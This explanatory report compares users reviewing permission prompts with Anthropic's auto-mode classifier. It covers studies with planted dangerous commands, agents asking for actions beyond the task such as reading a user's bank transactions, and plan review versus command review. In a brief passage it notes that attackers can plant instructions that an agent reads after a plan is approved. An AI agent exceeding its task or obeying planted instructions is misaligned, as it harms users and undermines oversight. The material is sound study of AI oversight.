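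Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested the alternative to its classifier, which is having users review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

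The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered at least 50 prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

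The study has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify changing that product's default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful because they are busy. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show whether people or auto mode would better judge an unwanted standing order. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused acceptable commands in this study.

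People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a harmless-looking file built from the raw invoices. Different groups saw an ordinary prompt, a prompt with the exact details of the action, the user's restriction with a full log, or the same information organised around the action's consequence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested people from outside the software industry, including one group that approved or denied every action in an agent's simulated day.

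| Reviewers | Unacceptable requests | Caught | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Volunteers with the restriction and full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Volunteers with the consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| People outside the software industry, asked in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

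The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the frequency of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who finds a problem in half the requests keeps looking for problems. In real use, almost every request is fine, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's study.

Asking the user can also let through actions that a judge was right to flag. In another group of the simulated-day experiment, a model handled some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and a user who agrees to an unrequested call has authorised it. But about 41% let it read their recent bank transactions, which the trip didn't require.

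Letting people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

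### Plans and single commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. It takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them are acceptable. Codex's model reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it examines, and nobody concludes that it isn't reading them. The evidence for inattention comes from the planted commands, especially the drop after 50 prompts.

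The gap between prompts and plans could mean people judge goals better than commands. A plan that includes "set up a monthly payment to the supplier" shows the user, in words they understand, a step they didn't ask for. A shell command may take expert knowledge to interpret, and the user sees it without the steps that led to it.

However, rejecting a plan means something different from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, the user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections may be requests for a different design, made while changing course is still easy. Plans also come up less often than commands, and the people who ask for them may be the ones who want to review them. The rejection rate also varies between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans, and warns that approving a plan doesn't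 show that anyone reviewed it carefully.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, offers some support for the idea that people pay more attention to goals. Developers said they interrupt agents mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often the developers are right.

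The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closer to separating how well people can judge actions from how the actions are presented. People caught far more of the unsafe actions when they could also see the exact details, the user's restriction and the earlier steps. The requests were still for single actions, so people can judge single actions much better when they know what those actions mean for the goal. Also stating the action's consequence helped a little more, but that difference could be due to chance. With the added information, the median decision took between 33 and 39 seconds, up from 16. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would show people the same fault once in a plan and once in a command.

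Even if people are better at judging plans, approving a plan can't replace checks during the run. "Pay the electricity bill" is a good plan, but an attacker can still change the account number or plant an instruction that the agent reads after the user approves the plan.

### Choosing the moment and the question

Users who see only the finished result may discover an early mistake only after the agent has built 20 more steps on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time an interruption takes against the time needed to find the error, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, confirmations during the task shortened it by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The method minimises time, so it suits mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work. To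 handle a mistake such as a payment to a thief, it would also have to count the lost money.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode instead encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the request or the agent's instructions call for them. The agent then has to guess what the user meant, and the classifier has to recognise a bad guess. Asking early would often take less effort. Wang and colleagues suggest having a model look for ambiguities before the task starts, while the user is still thinking about what they want.

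A judge could also report that it doesn't know. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete for a verdict. In their tests, the system blocked actions marked "unknown", and the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks when part of the record was missing. They suggest sending such cases to the user and stating what evidence is missing.

For the altered bill, a better prompt than "Allow payment?" would be "You asked me to pay your electricity bill. This bill gives a different account number from last month's. Pay £84.60 to the new account?" The user still has to ring the supplier to find out whether its account really changed, but the prompt shows them what to check.
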